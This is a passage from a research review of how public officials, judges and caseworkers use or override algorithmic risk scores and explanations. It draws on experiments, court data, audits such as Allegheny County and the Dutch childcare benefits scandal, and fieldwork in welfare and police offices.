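Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tried to find out why explanations sometimes lead to worse decisions. They asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants answered, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. About half of them also saw which features of the car had influenced the recommendation. The original model was 98 per cent accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was wrong in half the cases.

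On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times in 12 and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so the AI's advice made them slightly less accurate overall. Based on the published correlations, those who saw explanations made about 0.3 more switches from right to wrong than those who did not. With 200 people, a difference that size could easily be due to chance (p of about .14).

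The case for harm rests instead on a statistical model of what participants thought about the AI. People who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches, provided that their trust and sense of responsibility were equal. But they also tended to trust its competence more and to hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both of these went with more harmful switches. The model multiplies the links along each path and adds the results:

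- through trust in the AI's competence: 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.21
- through responsibility placed on the AI: 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.22
- directly from perceived transparency: −0.26

The total is 0.17, so on balance people who found the AI more transparent made more harmful switches. The path through responsibility resembles Cummings's moral buffer, in which people shift part of the blame to a computer.

However, the explanations did little to make the AI seem transparent (a link of 0.19). Multiplying this by 0.17 implies that explanations added only about 0.1 harmful switches per person. Matschak and colleagues also measured trust and responsibility after the task and did not assign them at random. Someone who had just followed the AI several times might call it competent to justify doing so. The experiment therefore gives a plausible account of how explanations could cause harm, but only weak evidence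 that they did.

Other research makes the account more plausible. Selten and colleagues cite an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues (2021), in which explanations persuaded people to follow incorrect recommendations. Mehrotra and colleagues cite Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell (2023), who found that listing the factors behind financial advice did not help people rely on it more appropriately. The most common finding, which also appears in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, is that explanations do not reliably help people reject bad advice. It is much less clear whether explanations usually make people follow more bad advice.

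One exception, also cited by Mehrotra and colleagues, is an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which visual explanations led people to use a classifier's recommendations more appropriately. We should expect this if the benefit depends on whether people can check the reasons against something they can see for themselves. A caseworker can compare "two undescribed deposits" with the sister's letter, but a participant who reads that demographics contributed 45 per cent to a patrol recommendation has nothing to compare that figure with.

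Matschak and colleagues recommend making people record their own judgment before they see an explanation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that such measures, which force people to think before accepting advice, can reduce over-reliance. But participants in the car-price and patrol experiments already gave a first answer, and explanations still did not clearly help them, so this step may be useful but seems unlikely to be enough on its own.

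People may also prefer not to see the reasons. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and used an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided the explanations less when these were described as purely financial or left out demographic details.

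These participants were not officials, but many officials have targets too. Suppose the benefits office puts its explanations behind a button and rewards caseworkers for each fraud they find. If Chan's result carries over, the caseworkers who gain most from a flag would be the least likely to press the button. An experiment that shows everyone the explanations would overestimate their effect there.

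### Explanations for citizens

Explanations have had a clearer effect on citizens than on officials. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, asked people about a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the algorithm raised their trust more than making it accessible did, although the effects varied between the two situations. In China, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*, again found that explanations raised trust, and that accessibility mattered as well. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) reports two experiments, with 717 and 1,005 people, on a mock version of a Dutch police system that advises the public. Explanations of any kind increased trust, and in the first experiment they also made people more likely to follow the advice. These results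 do not carry over to officials, because a citizen is judging whether the government has treated her properly, while an official has to decide whether a recommendation is right. The official also has her own experience, other evidence in the file and a superior to answer to. The police experiments suggest that people may trust a system more because the government made the effort to explain it, whatever the explanation contains. That may improve relations with the public, but an official who responded the same way would follow wrong recommendations more often.

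### Reasons written by language models

None of these experiments gave officials a recommendation with reasons written by a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI chatbots influence governments* describes evidence that ministers use chatbots to structure their ideas and organise information. AlgorithmWatch's small experiments on language models concern the risks of chatbots in government and do not measure whether written reasons change an official's decision.

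The police experiment is the closest comparison. Its system was a mock-up, so its one-sentence explanations were plausible arguments for whichever location the AI recommended, not the result of a calculation. A language model can also write a convincing case for either of two decisions, and its text might not describe how the software reached its recommendation. The officers' trust changed little, but they saw single sentences about work they knew well. A full page about the painter's own bank statements might be much more persuasive.

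A page written by a language model might also be more useful. Unlike the benefits office's scoring software, the model can read letters and phone notes, so it could point the caseworker to the sister's letter. But the caseworker might treat the page as a complete account of the file. If the model overlooked the letter, she would then be less likely to find it than if she had seen only the score of 0.81.

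A trial could separate these effects by showing four groups of caseworkers the same flags, some of which the researchers know to be wrong. The first group would see only the score. The second would also see a written argument for the flag, the third would see the strongest arguments on both sides, and the fourth would see links to the most relevant documents without any argument. If the written argument led caseworkers to follow correct and incorrect flags more often by the same amount, it would be persuading them without helping them tell the two apart.

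The office should also compare caseworkers' written decisions with the model's text. A caseworker who copies the model's reasons into the painter's file may leave a fuller explanation than she would have written herself. That would make it harder for a team leader rereading the file to tell whether the caseworker had checked anything.

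## Records and inquiries from systems in use

Agencies routinely store scores and decisions, often for years, and those decisions affect real people. A researcher could use the invented benefits office's database to find out how often caseworkers overrode the flag, whether they overrode it less as they got used to the software, and which of them overrode it most.

The database would contain the painter's score and the referral, but not whether the caseworker opened his sister's letter or why she decided as she did. It would also have no outcomes for applicants whom nobody investigated, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes the same gap in bail records, which cannot show whether a defendant who had to pay cash bail would have committed a crime if the judge had released him without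 it.

An override rate also doesn't show what the official would have decided without the advice. Researchers therefore look for situations where chance, a cutoff or an administrative accident gave similar cases different advice. Such studies are rare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there is still little evidence on how public-sector systems behave inside the organisations that use them. Most of the best evidence comes from American courts and one child-welfare hotline.

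### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which predicts from administrative records whether a child will be removed from home or reported again. Staff see one score from 1 to 20 for each report. If the predicted risk of removal reaches 18, the screen also shows a "mandatory" flag, and staff need a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

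For more than a year, some of these scores were wrong. Database queries run during a call returned zeros for some facts about a family's history, so the model missed events that were on record. Some inputs also changed for ordinary reasons, such as the county later identifying a different person as the perpetrator. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen. Most were the same or close, but some differed enough to add or remove a mandatory flag.

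Staff investigated 66 per cent of the reports that carried a mandatory flag, including 57 per cent of those flagged in error. The rate for correctly flagged reports must therefore have been above 66 per cent, and was probably about 71 per cent, judging from other figures in the study.

Hotline staff did better with scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the underscored families they visited, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range. This suggests that the hotline staff had picked out families who needed help.

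This is the best evidence from a working office that officials can resist bad scores, but "wrong" here means only that the software departed from its own formula. A correctly calculated score can also be wrong about a family. Staff may not have noticed the errors, since a worker who listened to an alarming call and gave the score little weight would have produced the same pattern. An agency would still want workers to do that.

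Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. Below the top of the scale, they investigated overscored families about as often as correctly scored families with the same displayed score. They rejected 43 per cent of the wrong mandatory flags, but nobody knows how many of the wrongly flagged families they would have investigated without a flag. If it was 45 per cent, the average for all reports, the wrong flags raised the investigation rate for these families by 12 percentage points.

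Reports that deserved a mandatory flag led to an investigation 58 per cent of the time before the tool arrived and 71 per cent afterwards, so the tool seems to have changed what staff did. It is hard to explain, then, why the rate after its arrival was about the same whatever score the screen showed, even when the score was more than 12 points too low. Errors that large were uncommon, so the estimates for them may be imprecise. The tool may also have led staff to consult the administrative records more.

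De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still open those records and see the missing history, and that they had learned the job before the tool existed. Someone hired later might not read the raw records as well.

The staff got no explanation of the score and could not see its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a list of inputs might have revealed the fault, since a worker could have noticed a zero where she knew there had been earlier reports. But she might also have trusted the list and not opened the records. The county's accident provides no evidence for either possibility, but it does show that officials can correct some errors without any explanation if they can check the facts independently.

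### A new recommendation in Kentucky

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) counts judges among street-level bureaucrats, but judges have more independence than most civil servants. No team leader rereads a judge's files, and a judge can usually depart from a recommendation without anyone's approval. Court studies therefore probably overstate how often a benefits caseworker would override similar advice.

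Kentucky judges received defendants' risk levels before they began receiving recommendations. An official from the pretrial service described each defendant over the phone, and the judge set bail within minutes. A law that took effect in June 2011 recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

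Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) evaluated the law as a whole. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and judges gradually moved back toward their old habits.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the same law to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the risk information behind it. The formula for the risk level stayed the same, so the main change for low- and moderate-risk defendants was the advice. Albright compared the change in their bail with the change for high-risk defendants, to remove the influence of anything that affected all bail decisions at that time. Across about 131,000 cases, decisions not to require money bail rose by 50 per cent for the defendants covered by the recommendation.

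Some of that increase occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already been using it in about 80 per cent of cases. After adjusting for the other cases, Albright found that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent for defendants near the cutoff between moderate and high risk. Albright also checked people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges learned nothing new from these defendants' risk level, but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

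If recommendations only conveyed information, they should have changed very little here. Albright argues that a recommendation protects the judge, who can blame the legislature if a released defendant commits a crime. McLaughlin and Spiess's model of blame predicts the same thing. But judges may also have responded because they now knew what elected lawmakers wanted, or because following the recommendation meant they didn't have to give a reason. The court data can't separate these motives.

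Despite this large effect, judges still appear to have overridden roughly half of the recommendations. Before the law, 32 per cent of all defendants got bail without a money condition, and an increase of half implies a rate of about 50 per cent afterwards.

According to an earlier paper by Albright that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for black defendants than for white ones, and judges in whiter counties followed such recommendations more often. This pattern resembles selective adherence, although the defendants' cases may also have differed in ways that the risk level did not capture.

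In 2013, Kentucky replaced its risk tool with the Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use. Since 2017, according to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, the state has used the assessment to release low-risk defendants without involving a judge.

### Young defendants in Virginia

Virginia introduced risk scores into felony sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison. Offenders who scored below a cutoff received a recommendation for diversion, a sentence other than jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just below the cutoff with those just above it. The two groups were nearly identical except for the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

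Judges diverted fewer than half of the offenders whom the tool recommended for diversion, and they seemed to use the scores less over time. In the version of their study published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac report no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

Age is a large part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gives them higher scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. The tool increased young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increase was 15 points. The judges may have believed the prediction and still thought that a 19-year-old deserved another chance. A researcher who had only the override rate might have attributed their decisions to algorithm aversion instead.

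This complicates the idea of appropriate reliance, which assumes that a recommendation is right or wrong by a standard that the official shares. Explaining how youth raised the score would not have settled the disagreement, and might have made judges discount the score more.

Judges' discretion did not always favour vulnerable groups. Racial disparities did not clearly change across Virginia, but they grew in the courts where the score had the most influence, partly because judges there were more lenient to high-scoring white defendants than to black defendants with the same score. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, also lists marital status and employment among the predictors of departures from the Virginia recommendations.

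Virginia designed its separate tool for sex offenders to permit longer sentences for those at high risk. Offenders just above a cutoff did get sentences 34 per cent longer than those just below, but average sentences fell after the state introduced the tool. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges political cover for leniency, much as Albright proposes for Kentucky.

### Two randomised trials

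*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, reports a field experiment with a serving judge in Dane County, Wisconsin. Clerks calculated the Public Safety Assessment in every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. The printout contained the scores, the criminal history and age used to calculate them, and a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court. The first year's data covered 1,891 cases.

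The clerks also calculated recommendations that the judge never saw, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could measure how often her decisions matched them anyway. The table uses their counts.

| Recommendation | Decision matched, not shown to judge | Decision matched, shown to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
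| All cases | 659 of 943 (70%) | 716 of 948 (76%) |

An ordinary court record would contain only the last column, so a reader could mistake 76 per cent agreement for heavy deference. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* presents a simple model in which a judge either defers or decides as she would have without advice. Under that model, these figures imply that she deferred in about 19 per cent of cases.

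The judge granted exactly 705 signature bonds in each group. The recommendations thus changed which defendants had to pay, but hardly changed how many.

To find out whether her decisions improved, Ben-Michael and colleagues had to work around the selective labels problem. They could not count the harmless defendants who had to pay bail, because nobody knew which of them were harmless. But that number equals the total number of harmless defendants minus those who got a signature bond. The total is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when one group's number is subtracted from the other's. If each group has 1,000 people, and 620 harmless defendants get signature bonds in the first group and 640 in the second, then the second group has about 20 fewer harmless people paying bail.

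By this method, the recommendations did not significantly change the judge's accuracy. Always following the algorithm would have been worse than leaving the decisions to her, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble.

These results come from one judge, so they do not show how judges in general respond. The county describes the officials who use the score as court commissioners. They do not have to follow the score, as the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* confirms. Random assignment ended in December 2019, and the county then began supplying the score for all eligible defendants in custody, according to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019).

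*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger trial of the same assessment, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Utah judges made the first decision from a paper file, without a hearing, and were much harsher than the algorithm. Based on the published shares, when the algorithm recommended release, judges required cash bail in about 80 per cent of cases if they couldn't see the recommendation and about 72 per cent if they could. Overall agreement with the algorithm rose by about 6 percentage points when judges saw its recommendations, nearly the same as in Dane County, although the Utah judges had disagreed with it far more often without them.

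The advice had a modest effect in both places, but neither trial tested the effect of reasons separately from that of the recommendation. Judges who saw the assessment also saw its inputs, which gave them something close to a local explanation, and no third group of judges received the recommendation alone.

### Whether judges' overrides are right

Judges' overrides look much worse elsewhere than in Dane County. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimate that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges made overrides that were no better than random.

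The two findings may be compatible. They concern different courts and algorithms, and the Dane County judge may belong to the minority who do better. The Dane County analysis also counts demanding cash bail unnecessarily as just as bad as releasing someone who commits a crime. An algorithm that recommends bail too readily does badly on that measure, but would do better if the measure gave much more weight to crime.

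Judges also differ greatly in how often they follow recommendations. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* found that 15 per cent of judges followed release recommendations less than 40 per cent of the time, while 22 per cent followed them more than 70 per cent of the time. When judges departed from a recommendation, it was often because they gave factors such as criminal history more weight than the algorithm did. The algorithm already included that history, so some of these judges may have counted it twice, as Green and Chen's participants seemed to do. Disclosing the inputs and weights would not change the mind of a judge who already knew the weights and thought they were too low.

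Public scrutiny can change how often judges follow an algorithm's advice without making their decisions better. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* studied bail judges in competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The algorithm stayed the same throughout, so the judges most likely feared being blamed for releasing someone it had marked as dangerous. This is stronger evidence that feeling accountable affects decisions than a questionnaire could provide, but it concerns elected officials, and most civil servants never face voters.

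### Very low override rates in Poland and Spain

European agencies have reported override rates far below those of American judges. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer-scored interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Staff could change a person's profile. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation, reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that they did so in 0.58 per cent of cases. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the profiling rules lacked a proper basis in statute, and the government abolished profiling in 2019.

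In Spain, police officers who handle reports of violence by a partner or former partner use VioGén, which the Interior Ministry introduced in 2007. An officer fills in a questionnaire, the system calculates a risk level, and the level determines what protection the police provide. The Eticas Foundation, which examines the social effects of algorithms, found in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers kept the calculated level in about 95 per cent of cases. This figure describes the original system, which the ministry replaced with VioGén 2 in 2025.

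The table puts these rates beside the American ones. The Kentucky, Dane County and Utah figures are calculated from published results.

| System | Who decides | Recommendation | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling | Job-centre staff | Profile that determines assistance | 0.58% |
| VioGén, first version | Police officers | Risk level | About 5% |
| Dane County | One judge | Signature bond or cash bail | 24% |
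| Allegheny County | Hotline staff | Investigate (mandatory flag) | 34% |
| Kentucky | Judges | No money bail | About half |
| Virginia | Judges | Diversion from jail or prison | More than half |
| Utah | Judges | Release without cash bail | 72% |

Judges override recommendations more often than supervised staff do, as we would expect given their independence. But the Allegheny staff needed a supervisor's approval and still rejected a third of the mandatory flags, so supervision doesn't always produce compliance. The recommendations also differed. Kentucky's legislature asked for more leniency than judges had been showing, which made frequent disagreement likely.

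The Polish and Spanish figures are weaker evidence of automation bias than they appear. Neither comes with a count of wrong outputs. Officials in both systems also helped produce the inputs, so an official who wanted a different result could have changed an answer without recording an override. People in Colombian municipalities apparently changed answers for this reason. In VioGén, officers could raise the calculated level but not lower it, so the 95 per cent includes any cases in which an officer thought the level was too high.

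Still, if the Polish staff were judging each case carefully and independently, they would have had to agree with the algorithm 169 times out of 170. Two experienced officials would be unlikely to agree that often about who needs which kind of help. A mixture of deference, adjusted answers and indifference seems much more probable, but the proportions can't be determined from the rate.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

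For years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents who received childcare benefits as fraudsters, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Several official bodies investigated. In July 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported on the tax authority's use of nationality. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), that December, and the government resigned a month later. The scandal may have made civil servants more cautious in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiment.

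From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model, trained on past applications, to score new ones for the risk of error, and staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. The Data Protection Authority found that from March 2016 to October 2018 the model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. It concluded that the model did not need this information and that using it was discriminatory. In December 2021 it fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data, including searches by nationality that officials ran without a model when looking for organised fraud.

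Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which draws on the official investigations, reports that the reviewing staff received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. This put them in the same position as the caseworker who saw only the score 0.81. The staff could ask the parents for evidence such as contracts and proof of payment.

The inquiries found that the tax authority applied an all-or-nothing rule, under which a parent who could not prove a small part of the childcare costs could lose the benefit for the whole year. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. The parliamentary committee therefore criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority.

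Some of the worst treatment also began without a score. In 2017 the National Ombudsman reported that officials had stopped paying benefits to 232 families because of suspicions about a childminding agency the families used. In 2019 an advisory committee under the former minister Piet Hein Donner described the handling of the case as "institutional bias", a judgment about how the organisation worked, not about the prejudices of particular employees.

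The findings show that the model used nationality, that people reviewed its selections, and that the discrimination continued for years. They don't establish that the reviewers trusted the score, so they support only part of the common account of the scandal, in which officials deferred to a biased algorithm. Testing the rest would require comparing how reviewers treated flagged applications with how they treated similar unflagged ones.

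The harm alone doesn't prove that reviewers deferred to the algorithm, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign parents apply, and 30 per cent of each group have a small gap in their paperwork. The model sends 20 Dutch and 40 foreign applications for review. The reviewers ignore the score, examine each file carefully and apply the all-or-nothing rule, so parents with even a small gap lose the whole benefit. This affects six Dutch and 12 foreign parents. Twice as many foreign parents lose the benefit because the model sent twice as many of their files for review, although no reviewer deferred to the algorithm or was prejudiced.

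Real reviewers may well have read a high score as a sign of fraud and examined those files more suspiciously. They may also have feared criticism for letting fraud through when politicians were demanding a tougher approach. Neither follows from the finding that the model used nationality.

It is equally unclear how a list of reasons would have affected reviewers. A reviewer who saw "not a Dutch national" on her screen might have recognised an unlawful input and reported it. But in an office where colleagues were already searching for fraud by nationality, she might have taken it as a good reason to examine the case more closely.

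## Interviews and fieldwork in public offices

Researchers who interview officials, or watch them work, can learn things about their reasoning that agency records leave out. But the samples are small, and officials don't always know or admit why they decided as they did.

### Combining, ignoring and deferring

For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services in the United States and Britain about three tools at four sites. Each interview lasted about an hour and included three invented cases. At two of the sites, staff were not yet using the tool in their everyday work, so they could only describe what they expected to do.

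Nine of the 13 people combined the tool's output with their own judgment. Snow calls this "artificing", after "satisficing", Herbert Simon's word for accepting a good enough decision. Five ignored the tool and one deferred to it, with two people counted in two categories. One practitioner who had decided against responding to a case would look at it again after seeing a score of 20, but might not change the decision.

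Artificing resembles appropriate reliance, but Snow counted anyone willing to reconsider a decision because of the tool as artificing, whether or not the change would have improved the decision. Seven of the nine also showed signs of bias in the invented cases. In one, the tool rated a boy as low risk apart from his poor school attendance, but staff had wrongly closed a nearly identical case the week before. Several practitioners said they would therefore treat the boy's case more cautiously. Snow interprets this as undue influence from a vivid memory, but acknowledges that it could also be reasonable learning from a recent mistake.

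Soares, Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2024) spent 45 hours observing staff at the Netherlands Police who use software to assess reports of online fraud, and interviewed 12 people. *Algorithmization at the Dutch National Police*, an early abstract (Soares, 2021), gives the software's name as Intelligent Crime Reporting. Staff welcomed how it organised the data, which left them more time for difficult assessments, but they mostly ignored its advice and relied on their professional judgment.

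These police staff worked at screens, so Cummings's idea of a moral buffer would predict that they defer to the software a good deal. One unit can't refute that prediction, but it shows that distance from citizens is not enough to make officials defer. The software may still have influenced the staff, since it arranged the information they used to form their own view.

Nearly all the Pennsylvania judges interviewed for *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) said they ignored the state's risk assessment tool for sentencing. Four judges were enthusiastic about other risk assessment tools or about other projects by the commission that developed this one. Only one of those four claimed to consult the sentencing tool regularly, and that judge said it had never affected whether they ordered a pre-sentence report.

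### Five conditions

Snow looked for differences between the practitioners who combined the tool with their own judgment and those who ignored it, and found five.

| Condition | Those who combined | Those who ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the tool | Could name many of its data sources and what it predicted | Knew little about its data or how it worked |
| View of human judgment | Acknowledged its limits and biases | Thought it superior to the tool |
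| Value of the tool | Expected to work faster or miss less | Saw nothing it would add |
| Opportunity to modify it | Could give feedback or suggest improvements | Felt that nobody acted on their feedback |
| Fit with expectations | Found that it mostly confirmed their views | Had seen scores that made no sense to them |

The first condition suggests that disclosure could help. Some practitioners rejected the tools because they believed software could not use qualitative information, although both machine-learned tools drew on case notes. A global explanation could have corrected that mistake. But people with the same training on the same tool understood it very differently, so an explanation may reach only those already interested.

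Another condition, seeing value in the tool, is almost the same as using it. The last condition, that the tool agrees with the practitioner, is concerning because a practitioner who accepts a tool for that reason gains little protection against her own errors. In *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (Veale, Van Kleek and Binns, 2018), a modeller in a justice ministry similarly said that professionals may use a model's output only when it matches their intuition.

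The opportunity to modify a tool seems to affect whether practitioners use it, even when the tool stays flawed. Two practitioners worked with the same rule-based system, whose data were often out of date. One had visited a school to discuss a flagged child and learned that the child had died. Her complaints about the data changed nothing, and she ignored the tool. The other joined a pilot to improve the data and sent her list of priority children to partner organisations two weeks before each meeting for them to update. She continued to use the tool. Snow derived all five conditions from the same 13 interviews, so they are best treated as hypotheses for a larger study to test.

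### Pressure to follow

The conditions mostly concern individuals, but officials also respond to what their organisation expects. Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels (2021) interviewed staff at several levels of the Berlin and Amsterdam police, which use similar software to predict where crime is likely. Université Laval's *L’algorithmisation au sein des organisations publiques* summarises their findings.

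Berlin's system, KrimPro, divides the city into about 4,500 squares, each 400 metres across, and estimates the burglary risk in each one every day. Local police received the results as coloured maps. They had no training in the system, regarded it as a black box and felt strong pressure to follow it. In Amsterdam, intelligence specialists combined such maps with their own knowledge before briefing officers on the street. The force required them to use the system but did not check whether they followed its output. Meijer and his colleagues call the Berlin arrangement an "algorithmic cage" and the Amsterdam one an "algorithmic colleague".

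The contrast suggests that explaining KrimPro would not have been enough to make Berlin's officers feel free to depart from it, because they would still have expected their superiors to check. But comparing only two cities can't establish whether monitoring, training or the specialists caused the difference. Also, the Berlin officers' accounts of pressure to follow the map don't prove that they patrolled the areas it recommended.

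Even within one organisation, officials may welcome some instructions and resent others. Veale and colleagues interviewed 27 people in five countries in late 2016, mostly modellers and project managers, so their evidence about front-line staff is largely second-hand. One former head of a national predictive policing programme recalled that helicopter pilots disliked being told where to fly, but that motorcycle officers were happy to follow a similar list because it let them catch one suspect after another, which was what they had joined to do.

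Following an algorithm can also save work. A police modeller told Veale and colleagues that users were disappointed when automatic crime maps resembled the ones they had been drawing with analysts, but that the new maps saved several days of labour. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors at the Allegheny County child-welfare hotline. They found that organisational pressures and incentives could affect reliance on the algorithm's score whether or not workers trusted it. When a family has a mandatory flag, a supervisor can avoid the override process by sending the family for investigation. That process is a burden of the kind McLaughlin and Spiess describe.

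### Changing the inputs

Some officials get the result they want without overriding the algorithm's recommendation. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports a two-year ethnography at a private, non-profit agency that provides child-welfare services for the state of Wisconsin. A researcher observed 80 team meetings and interviewed 20 staff.

The agency had to use an algorithm based on the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment (CANS), a 104-item questionnaire. Its designers meant it to help people discuss a child's needs and plan care. The algorithm turned the answers into recommended mental health services, a level of foster care from 1 to 5, and the amount the state would pay the foster parents, which rose with the child's needs.

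Caseworkers filled out the questionnaire with information from foster parents, and everyone involved knew how a child's needs affected the payment. Staff exaggerated those needs to raise rates they thought were too low, or to keep a good foster home from giving the child up. Some foster parents also pressed for higher scores. One supervisor described parents who had received $1,500 for a previous child and demanded the same for the next. Experienced caseworkers taught newer ones how to adjust the answers without attracting attention.

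Staff also changed scores for reasons other than money. One child became severely depressed around the holidays every year, and a foster parent had to stop working to provide care. CANS covered only the past 30 days, so staff raised the scores in advance. In other cases, the algorithm recommended a residential centre that had no places, and staff changed the scores until it recommended somewhere that did.

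Many of these changes helped the child, and the ethnography describes them as "repair work" as well as gaming. They also made the records false. Some children were sent to services they did not need, and the agency could no longer tell from the data how much help children required. A model trained on such records would treat the adjustments as facts about children.

An official's opinions can shape an algorithm's inputs even when she isn't trying to steer the result. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (2022) found that most of the factors that predicted the overall rating in another child-welfare risk assessment were caseworkers' impressions, such as how cooperative a parent seemed. After nearly 200 hours of fieldwork with the Netherlands Police, Donatz-Fest likewise found that officers' personal values shape the data they record. If a score based on such inputs agrees with the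 official who supplied them, the agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

### Working out the logic

Agencies sometimes withhold an algorithm's logic from their own staff to prevent this kind of steering. Allegheny County publishes documents about its screening tool online, but it deliberately told hotline workers little about the model. Most of the workers Kawakami and colleagues interviewed knew very little about how the tool worked, even after using it daily for years. One call screener asked the interviewer which facts the tool considered.

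The workers taught themselves what they could about how the tool scored families. They read a family's history and predicted the score before running the tool. They discussed surprising scores with colleagues, although the official procedure assigned only one call screener and one supervisor to each report. Some ran the tool without a relative and then with that relative included, to see how much the person's records changed the score. Their predictions became fairly accurate, but the scores still often surprised them.

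At one tax agency in Veale and colleagues' study, the head of analytics told auditors what the model was looking for, such as businesses likely to go bankrupt within six months, but not which indicators had raised a particular firm's risk. The agency feared that auditors would investigate according to those indicators and disregard the model's output, which it could test for bias. An analytics lead at another tax agency, however, said that explaining a model's logic won more support from the staff who used it. Neither agency seems to have compared auditors who received the reasons with auditors who did not.

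### Knowledge used to challenge and to steer

The Allegheny workers used what they had learned to question the tool. One supervisor knew that it tended to give high scores to families with many previous reports, so workers could discount a high score if the reports seemed to come from separated parents accusing each other. In another case, staff overrode a score that appeared to be high mainly because the tool had counted a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes a worker who dismissed a ten-year-old prison record as irrelevant to the present. The same research found that workers' decisions reduced the racial disparities in the tool's recommendations.

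These accounts support De-Arteaga and colleagues' suggestion that staff caught wrong scores by checking them against other information. But nobody followed up the individual families to see whether the overrides were right, and the workers may have remembered their successes best.

*Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection in which hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21 per cent when workers had access to an algorithm. The workers were well aware of which information the algorithm used and which only they had. This may have helped them combine the two, but the experiment tested the effect of access to the algorithm, so it doesn't show that knowing its inputs caused the improvement.

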